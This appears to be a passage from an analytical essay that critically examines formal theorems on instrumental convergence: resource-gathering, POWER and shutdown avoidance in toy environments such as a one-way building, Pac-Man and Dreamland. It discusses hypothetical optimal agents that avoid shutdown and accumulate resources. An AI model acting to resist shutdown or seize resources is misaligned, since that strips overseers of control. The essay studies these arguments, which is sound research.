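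The definition of a cheap lunch is stricter than this, because every step has to return what it used. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example, since panels take energy to make and return it later. But the energy used to make a panel doesn't come back at that step, so the plan fails their definition. The agent might still want the panels. Suppose a machine in h takes one unit to build and then produces four. The agent can burn one of a's bits to build the machine and use the output to flip the other three, for a score of 3 instead of 2. The theorems don't cover this investment, although it is an ordinary way to acquire resources.

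In the model, trade is another way to get resources out of a region. If the people in h would fight back, seizing their energy might bring in only one unit overall, while a bargain would bring in two. The agent then does better to trade, and scores 3. Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that agents will cooperate, but only as long as cooperation brings in more than force would.

The agent may also damage what it cares about while gathering resources. If burning a bit in h destroys one in a, the agent might as well have burned the bit in a, which yields the same unit of energy. The model rules out such side effects by making each region's next state depend only on its own state and the agent's action there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this isn't entirely realistic, since real physics has no built-in boundaries between regions. The agent is not in any of the regions, so by default it can't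 damage its own hardware while taking resources from them.

Time matters because the agent can flip only one bit per region at each step, and it has no energy at the first step. With three steps, it can flip at most two of a's bits, which it can already do without h, so h helps only if there are at least four steps. In the original model, the agent can take as many steps as it likes, and only the final state counts. Gallow's agent, which wants to deliver the milk as soon as possible, doesn't fit these assumptions. Thorstad's restatement of the model adds up utility over all the steps, so delays reduce the total.

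### How much is left to improve

In the last row of the table, the agent and the way extraction works are unchanged, but region a starts in its best state, so extra energy can't improve it. An agent indifferent to h still loses nothing by taking h's energy, but it no longer has a reason to. If each 1 in h were worth even a trillionth of a 1 in a, the agent would keep three 1s in h.

Whether a region is in its best state depends on the goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that if some actions produce more resources than they consume, and the extra resources make further actions possible, most agents will have a strong incentive to gather resources. But their theorems apply to one utility function at a time, and don't establish how many goals satisfy the conditions.

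Suppose the agent in the small example wants region a to match a particular four-bit pattern, and gets one point for each matching bit. There are 16 possible patterns. Region a starts as 0000, so an agent that wants 0000 has no use for energy. For each of the other 15 patterns, energy from h allows a higher score, because without it the agent can't correct every wrong bit. The weak claim about energy is therefore true for 15 of the 16 goals.

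However, the agent needs only one unit for each bit it has to correct. It needs one for 0100, two for 0110, and all four only for 1111. So in this tiny world, 15 of the 16 goals give the agent no reason to take everything, despite the claim in the paper's introduction that rational agents will tend to "seize all available resources".

The two claims are much closer in a bigger world. If there are ten regions like a, the agent's goal is a pattern of 40 bits. Only about one pattern in a hundred million differs from the starting state in fewer than four places. For any other pattern, the agent can use all of h's bits, or all but one. The four bits in h are as easy to burn as before, but their energy can now improve far more. An agent with access to a hundred regions like h would again have more energy than most of these goals require.

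### Is the model too specific?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney objects that theorems of this kind make substantial assumptions about the agent's situation. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's assumptions include separate regions, choices about how to allocate resources among them, and particular rules for how regions change and produce new resources. Tarsney argues that such results give only limited support to the idea that something is useful in "a wide range of situations", as Bostrom's formulation requires.

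He also complains that these theorems assume particular kinds of goals, especially goals that add up discounted rewards over time. That doesn't apply here, because this model counts only the final state. But the model does restrict goals in a different way. It adds up separate utilities for each region, so it can't represent an agent that wants two regions to look alike, whatever they look like.

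One reply is that the framework can also describe worlds where extraction uses up many resources or where resources can't be moved between regions. If energy from h works only in h, for example, we can label those units and let only actions in h use them. The model still describes this world correctly, but Theorem 2 doesn't apply to it. So several of the assumptions are better understood as conditions to check in a given environment. This reply doesn't work for the separation between regions or the agent's place outside them, because the framework builds those in.

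Tarsney's defence of his own theorems, which also depend on idealised conditions, suggests another reply. Good's theorem shows that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximiser, and Tarsney points out that this result is informative even though information is almost never free. Similarly, Theorem 2 could be a useful guide to worlds where its conditions hold only approximately.

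How much this helps depends on which condition fails and by how much. The agent can lose half of h's energy in transit and still benefit from taking it. But if each bit it burns in h destroys one in region a, the benefit disappears, even though h's bits are as easy to burn as before. So ignoring transport losses in an approximation may be harmless, while ignoring pollution may not be.

I think Tarsney is right that the theorems alone don't establish that resources are useful in a wide range of situations. They show that resources are useful when certain conditions hold, but not how often those conditions hold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figures for sunlight and living matter are a start, but they measure only how much energy there is, not what resources it would take to collect or what else collecting it would damage.

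## A branching graph: more options and the symmetry that makes them count

Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave open how many goals a resource would serve. Turner and colleagues count goals directly, by asking which move is best for more of a goal's permutations. Their agent has more or fewer options depending on where it is, rather than a pool of resources, and the theorems are about when having more options helps.

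Their main example has eight states. The paper labels them with symbols, but they are easier to follow as rooms in a building with one-way doors:

| Room | Where the agent can be at the next step |
|---|---|
| Start | Left hall, right hall or shutdown |
| Left hall | Top left or bottom left |
| Top left | Bottom left |
| Bottom left | Bottom left or top left |
| Right hall | Top right or bottom right |
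| Top right | Top right or bottom right |
| Bottom right | Bottom right or top right |
| Shutdown | Shutdown |

The agent can't return to the start once it has left. The two sides are mirror images, except that the agent can stay in the top right room indefinitely but has to leave the top left room as soon as it arrives.

A policy's visit distribution is the list of its discounted visits to each state, like the columns of visits for the man and his boat. If the agent goes right and then stays in the top right room, its discounted visits are 1 to the start, γ to the right hall and γ²/(1 − γ) to the top right room. When γ is 0.9, these are 1, 0.9 and 8.1. Turner and colleagues treat each visit distribution as one of the agent's options. Six of the options from the start go right first, four go left first, and one goes to shutdown.

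Some of these options are never the single best choice. An agent that walks back and forth between the two right-hand rooms would do at least as well by staying in whichever gives more reward. A visit distribution is undominated if it is the single best one for some reward function and discount rate, which walking back and forth on the right never is. Walking back and forth on the left is undominated because it is the only way to keep visiting the top left room.

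### How much the agent can do from each room

The formula for POWER is:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the value of the best policy starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and the average is over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The discounts on all later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average reward per step.

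Suppose each room's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. From shutdown, the agent stays in the same room forever, so its POWER is 1/2. From the bottom right room, it can be in the better of two rooms at every step. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so the agent's POWER there is 2/3.

The bottom left room is more complicated. If the top left room is the better one, the agent can go there at the first step, but it has to be back in the bottom left room at the second. So it gets the better room at odd-numbered steps, worth 2/3 on average, and the bottom left room at even-numbered steps, worth 1/2. Turner and colleagues give the result as

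(2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

which is 0.61 when γ is 0.5 and 0.59 when γ is 0.9. As γ approaches 1, it falls towards 7/12, or about 0.58. For a very impatient agent, it is close to 2/3, because such an agent cares only about the next step, and for one step the two sides are equally good. The halls have the same POWER as the bottom rooms on their sides, since the agent's next step from either one is to the top or the bottom room. So an agent at the start gets more POWER by going right than by going left.

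Counting the rooms the agent could reach would miss this. In a deterministic world, an older measure called information-theoretic empowerment depends on how many states the agent could be in after a given number of steps. That number is two whether the agent starts in the bottom left or the bottom right room, however many steps ahead one looks.

POWER also assumes that the agent finds the best policy. You could buy a winning lottery ticket, but as Turner and colleagues point out, it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They describe one passage that leads to two outcomes by routes that are easy to find, and another that leads to three outcomes, two of which each require finding one particular action among 10^(10^10). The second passage has more POWER for most goals, but an explorer who doesn't know which actions lead to those two outcomes can do more in the first.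 A second version of POWER, based on the policies the agent knows about, ranks the first passage higher.

### Swapping the rewards

Any ranking by POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only possible goal is to be in the shutdown state, that state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues deal with this by comparing each goal with its permutations.

An involution can show that one place offers everything another does, under different names. It relabels states by swapping some pairs and leaving the rest alone, so applying it twice restores the original labels. One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if some involution turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. In the building, the involution swaps each room on the left with its counterpart on the right. It turns the four plans that begin by going left into four of the six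 that begin by going right. The other two plans that begin by going right both end with the agent settling in the top right room.

The orbit of a goal is the set of all its permutations. A goal that gives 1 to one room and 0 to the others has an orbit of eight, one for each room. A goal with eight different rewards has an orbit of 40,320. An inequality holds "for most goals" if, in every orbit, the first side is strictly greater for at least as many members as the second side is. A goal here can be a single reward function or a probability distribution over reward functions.

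**Proposition 6.6.** If the visit distributions available from state s contain a copy of the undominated ones available from state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most goals with bounded rewards, at every discount rate from 0 to 1. If s also has an undominated visit distribution outside the copy, the reverse claim is false at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

This puts the bottom right room above the bottom left room, and the bottom left room above shutdown. These comparisons are pairwise, and a different set of goals may form the majority in each, so there may be no majority for the whole ranking.

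The next result is about what the agent does.

**Proposition 6.9.** Suppose the visit distributions that begin with action a at state s contain a copy of those that begin with action a′.

1. If the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER on average as a′ for most goals with bounded rewards.
2. If the only way from s to the states beyond a and a′ is to take one of these two actions at s, or an action with exactly the same effects as one of them, then a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′ for most goals.

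Both parts hold at every discount rate from 0 to 1. If *a* also allows a visit distribution that is outside the copy and undominated among all those available from *s*, both reverse claims are false at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

In the building, a is going right and a′ is going left, and all the conditions hold. The agent can't return to the start, and it can reach the left-hand rooms only through the left hall and the right-hand rooms only through the right hall. The extra option is the plan of going straight to the top right room and staying there.

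The proof of the second part pairs up the votes. For a single reward function it goes like this:

1. Take any goal for which going left is optimal and going right is not.
2. Swap the rewards of the left-hand rooms with those of their counterparts on the right.
3. Each plan on the left has a mirror image on the right that visits the matching rooms at the same times. So there is now a plan on the right worth as much as the best plan on the left used to be.
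4. Each plan on the left is now worth what its mirror image on the right was worth before, and none of those was as good as the best plan on the left. So the left has nothing to match the right.
5. Shutdown is worth the same as before, because the swap doesn't touch it. It didn't beat the left before, so it doesn't beat the right now.
6. Going right is therefore optimal for the swapped goal, and going left is not.

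Swapping twice restores the original goal, so no two goals that favour the left can have the same partner. At least as many goals must therefore favour the right as favour the left. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a goal that is best met by settling in the top right room may lose its best plan when its rewards move to the left.

Every agent in this argument knows what it wants and how the building works, so it goes to the place it likes best. For more of the goals, that place is on the right. An agent that goes right isn't keeping its options open while it decides what it wants, as a student might by choosing a broad degree.

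### Counting the votes

The orbits are small enough to count by hand if the rewards are simple. In the first case, one room has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. In the second, γ is above 0.9, and one room has a reward of 1, another has 0.9 and the rest have 0. The rewards in the second case can be assigned in 8 × 7 = 56 ways.

| Rewards | Right is best | Left is best | Shutdown is best | All tied |
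|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on one room | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0.9 on two rooms | 25 | 20 | 11 | 0 |

In the first row, the agent goes wherever the reward is. Each side has three rooms, so the right has no advantage. (If the reward is on the start, the agent's actions make no difference.) The proposition still holds for this orbit because "at least as many" includes a tie.

In the second row, the swap pairs the 20 votes for the left with 20 of the votes for the right. The other five votes for the right all have the reward of 1 in one of the top rooms. For example, an agent with 1 in the top right room and 0.9 in the bottom left room goes right. After the swap, it has 1 in the top left room and 0.9 in the bottom right room, and it still goes right, because it could be in the top left room only half the time. The right has a majority only because the agent can't stay in the top left room.

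Shutdown is the best choice in 11 assignments, more than one might expect for a single room. It is best in all seven assignments where it has the reward of 1. It is also best in four where it has 0.9, because the 1 is in the start, either hall or the top left room, and the agent can't stay in any of those. A less patient agent chooses shutdown more often, because it is one step closer than the rooms beyond the halls. When γ is 0.8, going right is best in 23 assignments, going left in 19 and shutdown in 14.

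If all eight rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent is extremely patient, going right is best about 47% of the time, going left 29%, and shutdown 24%. The theorems use "most" to compare two options at a time, and in this example going right is best more often than either alternative but less than half the time overall.

Exact ties also affect an informal example in the paper, in which Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot moving through a room with a vase would tend not to break the vase immediately, since that would reduce its options. The smallest model of this has two states besides the start, one with the vase intact and one with it broken. The robot can keep the vase intact or break it later, but it can't mend it. If a goal gives more reward for an intact vase, the best action is to leave it alone, and if it gives more for a broken one, the best action is to smash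 it at once. Swapping the two rewards turns each kind of goal into the other, so there are always equally many of each. Leaving the vase alone keeps the option of breaking it later, but no goal in this model makes that the best choice. A more detailed model of the room could break the tie.

All of these counts weight each permutation equally, whether or not anybody would ever build an agent with that goal. Turner and colleagues say so in a footnote, and note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad thinks this makes the counts a poor guide to behaviour. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those two numbers would make him a robber, but he denies that he could easily have turned out that way, and adding more crimes to the list, each with its own permutations, would not make it more likely. This is a good objection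 to using the theorems to forecast what agents will want, but the count still shows that the right-hand side of the building can accommodate more goals.

### Shutdown and the long run

Proposition 6.9 compares right with left, but it doesn't compare either of them with shutdown, because no swap makes a shutdown plan match a plan that goes left or right. An agent that shuts down spends every later step in the same room, whereas an agent that goes left or right has to pass through a hall first.

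Turner and colleagues get a result about shutdown by changing what the agent maximises. An average-optimal agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so anything temporary, such as the walk through the hall, has no effect on the average. Only the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run matters, and they call this set of shares a recurrent state distribution. The agent can reach six of these distributions from the start. It can spend all its time in the bottom left, top right, bottom right or shutdown room, or divide its time equally between the two rooms on the left or the two on the right.

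**Theorem 6.13.** Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run distributions available from s. Suppose D contains a copy of D′, and no distribution in D or D′ shares a state with any undominated distribution outside both sets. Then, for most goals, D is at least as likely as D′ to contain a distribution that is average-optimal. If D contains an undominated distribution outside the copy, the same claim with D and D′ swapped is false.

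Let D be the long-run distributions on the right and D′ the one at shutdown. Swapping shutdown with the top right room gives the required copy of D′ within D. The remaining distributions are all on the left, so they share no rooms with D or D′. The right therefore does at least as well as shutdown for most goals, and the same argument works for the left. As a corollary, average-optimal agents tend not to end up in any particular room where they could stay forever, as long as another such room is available. Since a shut-down agent can't go anywhere else, Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, and apply the same reasoning to dying in Pac-Man.

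The change from discounted to average reward is easy to overlook. Thorstad restates the results without it, claiming that going left beats or ties with shutdown for most goals at every discount rate. A small orbit refutes this. Suppose one room has a reward of −1 and the others have 0, so the agent only wants to avoid the bad room. If that is the left hall or the bottom left room, every plan on the left goes through it and shutdown doesn't. Going left is better only if the bad room is shutdown itself. So shutdown is better for two of these goals and going left for one, at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. An average-optimal agent doesn't mind a single visit to the left hall, so each option is better for one goal, as Theorem 6.13 allows. Turner and colleagues leave connecting the results on average reward with discount rates close to 1 to future work. None of Thorstad's objections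 depends on this error.

### Where the symmetry fails

The theorems give sufficient conditions, and many environments don't meet them. A single extra door can make the difference.

Suppose the agent can go back from the left hall to the start. It can now circle between those two rooms forever, which it can't do on the right, so the right no longer contains a copy of the left. The majority can also switch to the left. With a reward of 1 on one room, the left now gets four votes and the right still gets three, because the agent can revisit the start only from the left. If both halls have a door back, the mirror argument works again when done by hand. But neither part of Proposition 6.9 applies, because the agent can return to the start after going left and can reach shutdown from beyond either hall.

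Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, the states' POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. So if an agent can pick up a tool or put it down in a single step, holding the tool adds almost nothing to a patient agent's POWER, however useful the tool is, because an agent without it can get it in one step.

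Loops of different lengths don't match either. Suppose the left side is a circular corridor of three rooms, which the agent has to keep walking round, while the right side has two rooms where it can stay. In the long run the agent spends a third of its time in each corridor room, and relabelling the rooms can't turn that into spending all its time in one room. If the agent maximises average reward, which side is better more often depends on the rewards. When one of the five rooms has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0, the corridor is better for three of the five choices of room and the right side for two. When the chosen room has −1 instead, the right side is better for three choices and the sides tie for the other two, because the agent can avoid a bad room on the right but not in the corridor.

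The theorems cover environments with chance in them, but only if the probabilities match as well. Suppose the left hall has a loose floorboard that sends the agent to shutdown with probability 0.37. Every plan on the left now includes a 37% chance of shutdown and no plan on the right has a matching probability, so the copy that the theorems require no longer exists, even though the floorboard seems only to count against going left. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance makes the condition hard to satisfy, and hope that future work will deal with sets that are "almost similar". There is some reason to expect it could. If the floorboard gave way once in a million times, the value of each plan would hardly change, and only goals that rated the two sides almost equally could switch their preference. This argument isn't a proof, and it gets weaker as the probability grows.

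They are fairly optimistic that the conditions often hold, because many of the environments researchers use to train agents are spatially regular. If a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, for instance, its long-run distributions divide into three matching sets. This regularity is harder to find in a town, where streets lead to different places and only some doors open both ways.

### When POWER is a detour

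Even when one state clearly has more POWER than another, most goals may not favour going there. The blog post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, about an early version of this work, illustrates this with a choice of school. A student can go to college and then take up one of two careers, or go to trade school for a third. After finishing trade school, the student can still go to college.

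Trade school leaves all three careers open, while college leaves only two. If the careers are worth independent random amounts between 0 and 1, the best of three is worth 3/4 on average and the best of two is worth 2/3, so trade school has more POWER. But each career is equally likely to be the student's favourite, and college leads to two of the three. For two thirds of the goals, trade school would only delay the career the student wants. Turner and colleagues use a small graph with the same numbers to prove that an action can lead to more POWER and still be optimal less often.

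The two measures give different results because POWER averages over how well the agent could do, whereas the vote counts only which route is best for each goal. This is close to the distinction between the weak claim and the pursuit claim. A trade school certificate is useful to have, since already having one makes nobody worse off and some people better off, but it is worth getting for only a third of the students.

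Rohin Shah, later one of the paper's authors, suggested the example. He and Vanessa Kosoy had noticed that Alexander Turner, its first author, was reading too much into an early theorem that connected how much a set of possibilities contributes to POWER with how often those possibilities are optimal. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner concedes that this was "a bit tautological", because the contribution to POWER already depended on how often the possibilities were optimal, so nobody could use one to learn the other. He also gives up on proving that agents always seek the states with the most power or resources, because such a state can be too far out of the way.

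The later results avoid the circularity, because you can check for a copy by looking at the graph, without knowing how often anything is optimal. On detours, Turner and colleagues reply that POWER and the vote give the same answer at a real fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. The student isn't at a real fork, because trade school leads to college too. They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. That seems plausible for death and shutdown. It is less obvious for gathering resources, because someone who stops to earn money can usually still do most of what they could have done otherwise, only later.

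### From options to resources

Turner and colleagues start from the hypothesis that intelligent agents seek resources and power, but their theorems are about options and long-run outcomes. They return to resources in the closing discussion, where they conjecture, "extrapolating from our results", that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They don't prove this, and they say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking takes power away from others. The building example can't show this effect because it has only one agent.

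Later descriptions of the work are less careful about the difference between options and resources. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes instrumental convergence as the claim that most objectives are best served by gaining "power and resources", and says that two of its chapters prove reasonably broad conditions under which this holds. One of these chapters is the paper on options. The other, written as a paper with Prasad Tadepalli, shows that the tendency doesn't require optimal agents, because many other ways of making decisions also produce it, provided that changing their settings can redirect them from one outcome to another. This extends the conclusion to more agents, but the conclusion is still about options rather than resources.

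Thorstad calls his version of this complaint "premise shifting". The argument he is criticising needs the premise that many kinds of agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. The theorems most directly support the claim that agents tend to avoid shutdown. In his view, that claim helps later in the argument, as an answer to the suggestion that people could simply switch off an agent that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't establish that agents would try to take over in the first place.

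He considers two arguments that might fill the gap. The first is that keeping options open requires taking as many resources as possible, partly so that humans can't use them to close the options off. He replies, following Gallow, that disempowering people may also close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. And an agent might value its options, but not enough to cause a catastrophe. The second argument is that the theorems already establish power-seeking because they are about POWER. But POWER is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales or drink green tea also does better with more of it.

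Thorstad seems right about what the theorems establish. The charge of shifting premises is a little unfair to the paper, which calls its conjecture a conjecture, but it fits the wording of the thesis. The charge also isn't an argument that the conjecture is false. Whether more resources mean more options depends on the environment, and we can work out the answer in a small enough one.

Suppose an agent can walk straight to the beach or the hills, or spend a day fetching a coin first. With the coin, it can go to the beach, the hills, or through a toll gate to an island. The agent is extremely patient and wants to be in its favourite place, which is equally likely to be any of the three. This is the same structure as the careers example, with the coin in place of trade school. The coin raises the agent's POWER from 2/3 to 3/4, but fetching it is best for only one goal in three.

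More generally, suppose m places are open to everyone and k more lie behind the gate:

| Open places | Places behind the gate | POWER without the coin | POWER with the coin | Goals for which fetching it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 83% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 17% |

Fetching the coin raises POWER from m/(m + 1) to (m + k)/(m + k + 1) and is best for k/(m + k) of the goals. That is a majority only if the coin opens more places than were already open (k > m). The last two rows have the same twelve places, the same agent and the same coin, but fetching the coin is best for most goals in the row where most places are behind the gate, and the coin is nearly worthless in the other.

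Other changes to the environment matter just as much. If the coin lies on the agent's path and takes no time to pick up, picking it up is optimal for every goal and necessary for goals that require the island. If the last ferry to the beach leaves while the agent is fetching the coin, the agent gains access to the island but loses access to the beach, so the coin adds no POWER.

Proposition 6.9 applies to resources only if everything the agent could do without the resource has a counterpart, at the same time step, among the things it could do with it. The resource must therefore take no longer to acquire than the alternative, leave the agent's other plans intact, and be something the agent can hold without having to use it. The coin on the path nearly meets these conditions, but a night job doesn't. The count also changes if being at the beach with the coin and being there without it can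 be treated as different outcomes. There are then three outcomes with the coin and two without it, so fetching it is best for three goals in five instead of one in three.

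## Pac-Man, Dreamland and a small grid: how the description of states changes the count

Treating the beach with the coin and the beach without it as two outcomes changed the count for fetching the coin, although the beach, the gate and the coin stayed the same. Any count of options needs a rule for telling outcomes apart. The rule was obvious in the building, since few people would disagree about how many rooms it has, but it is less clear in other environments.

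### Pac-Man without the score

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eats pellets and avoids ghosts. Turner and colleagues keep the maze and the ghosts but drop the score, so a goal can be any assignment of rewards to the game's states. In their example, a ghost is just to the player's left. If the player goes left, it dies and the game enters a "game over" state, which shows the final position of everything on the board and never changes. The player can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes by going another way, so average-optimal agents tend not to go left.

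*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) reduces Pac-Man to three endings: immediate death, a cherry and an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, each representing a different goal. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and a fruit gets it in the other four. With a thousand endings, all with different rewards, immediate death is best for one goal in a thousand.

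Few of these goals have anything to do with playing well, and some reward dying somewhere else. Because the final screen shows the board, dying in the top corner is a different outcome from dying in the bottom corner. An agent that gets its highest reward for dying in the top corner stays alive only long enough to get there. If the screen went blank after every death, all deaths would be the same outcome, and no goal could reward one more than another.

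### Splitting the game-over screen

Several people have objected that the theorems therefore depend on arbitrary modelling choices. Why should "game over" be one state, when someone could describe it as a million states that happen to look alike? If there are 999 other endings, the count changes as follows:

| States that count as dying on the left | Share of goals for which going left is best |
|---|---|
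| 1 | 0.1% |
| 999 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

In another version of the objection, a student writes about everything she does in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog is part of the state, two routes to the same career lead to different states because the blog entries differ. The graph of states becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere, and every state has the same POWER.

Alexander Turner used to accept this objection, but he rejects it in *MDPs are not subjective*. A trained agent takes in some encoding of the state, such as a camera image or a game screen, and produces an encoded action, such as a number sent to a motor. Once the designers have chosen both encodings and connected the agent to some part of the world, the world determines what the agent observes after each action. If the next observation depends only on the current one and the latest action, the result is a Markov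 decision process, and nobody can then choose a different set of states for it.

On this view, saying that "game over" is really five googolplex states (a googolplex is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) is a factual claim about the agent's encoding. It implies that someone could, in theory, write a reward function that distinguishes all those variants. Turner thinks the claim is false, but agrees that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to make the agent die immediately.

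The agent would also have to be able to choose among the variants. In the version with three endings, suppose the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. With a single game-over screen, dying is best for a third of the goals. Now suppose the screen displays a random serial number from 1 to 1,000, each with its own reward. The expected reward for dying is then the average of a thousand rewards, which is almost exactly 1/2, so dying is best only when both fruits are worth less than that, which is true for about a quarter of the goals. If the agent could pick the serial number, dying would be best for 99.8% of the goals.

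Splitting every outcome equally makes no difference either. Suppose all thousand endings are deaths on different boards, and the machine lets a dead player enter three initials. Each board then has 26³ = 17,576 possible final screens, and going left is still best for one goal in a thousand. But if only players killed by the ghost on the left could enter initials, going left would be best for about 95% of goals.

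Turner's reply works for an agent that already exists, because its designers have settled the encoding. But it also means that the count depends on the encoding as well as on the maze and the ghosts. Another agent could play on the same machine with a sensor that detects only whether "game over" is on the screen. No goal defined on that sensor's readings could distinguish one death from another.

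### Dreamland

Thorstad challenges the counting argument by replacing the shutdown state in the previous section's building with Dreamland, a network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent can do on the left or the right. The same theorem that favoured going right then favours entering Dreamland. The states in Dreamland could be harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep.

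Three dream states are enough if the agent can also stay in any of them, because they can then stand in for the right hall and the two rooms beyond it. The table shows the best choice for a very patient agent when the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The first row describes the original building, which has a single shutdown state.

| Dream states | Dreamland is best | Right is best | Left is best |
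|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| 3 | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| 10 | 76% | 15% | 8% |
| 100 | 97% | 2% | 1% |

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could easily remove the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the dream states are and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but if a hundred similar states are no more attractive than one, we can't infer much from shutdown being a single state.

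Even if most agents would enter Dreamland, it isn't clear that this would make anyone safer. A robot that values only delivered coffee gives every dream state a reward of 0, so it stays awake. The model also assumes that Dreamland is secure, but in practice counting sheep requires a working computer, which somebody could unplug. An agent with a favourite sheep would then have the same kind of reason to resist shutdown as an agent with a favourite room.

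However, the coffee robot is also a problem for the original argument. If we can't predict from a count over all permutations what the robot will do about Dreamland, we can't predict from it what the robot will do about shutdown either. Thorstad can make this point even if Dreamland isn't a practical safety measure.

Turner's point about encodings only partly helps with the other option. If the agent's encoding is the same for every dream, Dreamland is a single state for that agent, and the first row of the table applies. We can still count options if we count only those the agent can distinguish. But Thorstad's sophisticated agent can tell the dreams apart, even though it doesn't care which one it is in.

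The theorems don't cover a set of goals that each give nearly the same reward to all hundred dreams. If one of these goals rewards a room much more than the dreams, swapping that room's reward with one dream's reward produces a goal that values that dream far above the others. The pairing argument works only if this new goal is also in the set, and it isn't.

To keep the conclusion about shutdown, a defender would have to explain why goals should distinguish between rooms but not between dreams. There may be a good explanation, since people mostly build machines to change things outside the machine. But this is an assumption about goals that doesn't follow from the graph. If goals also ignored the differences between rooms on the same side, only three outcomes would remain (left, right and Dreamland), and each would be best for a third of the goals.

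### One agent and 1,680 permutations

Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about any particular agent from facts about permutations. He considers an agent that values shutdown at 3, the two rooms on the left at 2 each, the two rooms on the right at 1 each, and the start and both halls at 0. This agent shuts itself down. If we swap the rewards for shutdown and the bottom right room, it goes right. If we instead swap the rewards for shutdown and the top left room, it goes left when γ is above about 0.78. It has to be this patient because it can be in the top left room only half the time.

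There are 1,680 different ways to assign these eight values to the eight rooms. For an agent that maximises average reward, going left or right beats shutdown in 1,210 of them, shutdown is best in 321, and the two tie in 149. So Thorstad is right to grant that avoiding shutdown is best under most permutations. But the agent acts on the values it has, and shutdown is best under those. Thorstad calls the facts about permutations "motivationally inert".

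Thorstad thinks the most natural response is that the agent was lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other 1,679 assignments. If we train many such agents, the response goes, we should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that the model doesn't include training, so we can't use it to work out which assignments could easily have come about. As in his example of the old lady, he doubts that an agent with a reasonable capacity for moral learning would be so easy to change. He thinks even imperfect training would teach it that shutdown is better if the alternatives involve terrible harm to people.

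How convincing this is depends on which values we swap. Training would probably strongly discourage swapping the values of help and robbery, but it might not discourage at all swapping the values of two outcomes that never came up in training, or that looked the same to the people giving the rewards. Turner and colleagues suggest that even designers trying to specify a good reward function may find it hard to pick a permutation that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They don't prove this, and counting permutations couldn't prove it.

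### Goals that attach to features

In later work, Turner also dropped the assumption that every permutation is a goal somebody might specify. Designers reward things they can observe, such as the dots Pac-Man eats or a touchdown in a football game, rather than choosing a separate number for each of a trillion states. Most permutations of such a goal would assign high and low rewards to states without any simple rule. So he considered goals that give a weight to each of a few features, and permuted the weights.

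One of his examples has a starting square, two squares on the left and three on the right. On the left, one square is blank and one has a triangle. On the right, one is blank, one has a circle and one has a star. The agent can stop on any of them and maximises average reward. If each square has its own reward, and the agent has any reason to leave the start, going right is best for three goals in five.

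Now suppose the goal depends only on the shape under the agent. A square's feature vector lists its features as numbers, here one for each shape. The triangle is (1, 0, 0), the circle is (0, 1, 0), the star is (0, 0, 1), and every blank square is (0, 0, 0). The goal gives each shape a weight, and blank squares on either side are worth zero. If the three weights are different and at least one is positive, going right is best for two in three permutations of the weights. If all three are negative, a blank square is best, so the two sides tie.

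In this case, the coarser description makes the majority bigger, but a coarser description can also make it smaller. Suppose a goal in Pac-Man can depend only on whether the player is alive or dead. The thousand endings then no longer affect the count, because there are only two weights and two ways to assign them. Staying alive is best under one assignment and dying is best under the other.

Turner's next grid has five squares, and the features are the agent's coordinates. The agent starts at (0, 0). The third row of the table below shows a variation with some negative coordinates.

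| Features | Feature vectors one way | Feature vectors the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Left: (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) | Right: (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) |
| Coordinates | Up: (0, 1) | Right: (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) |
| Coordinates on both sides of zero | Left: (−1, 0), (−1, −1) | Right: (1, 0), (1, 1) |

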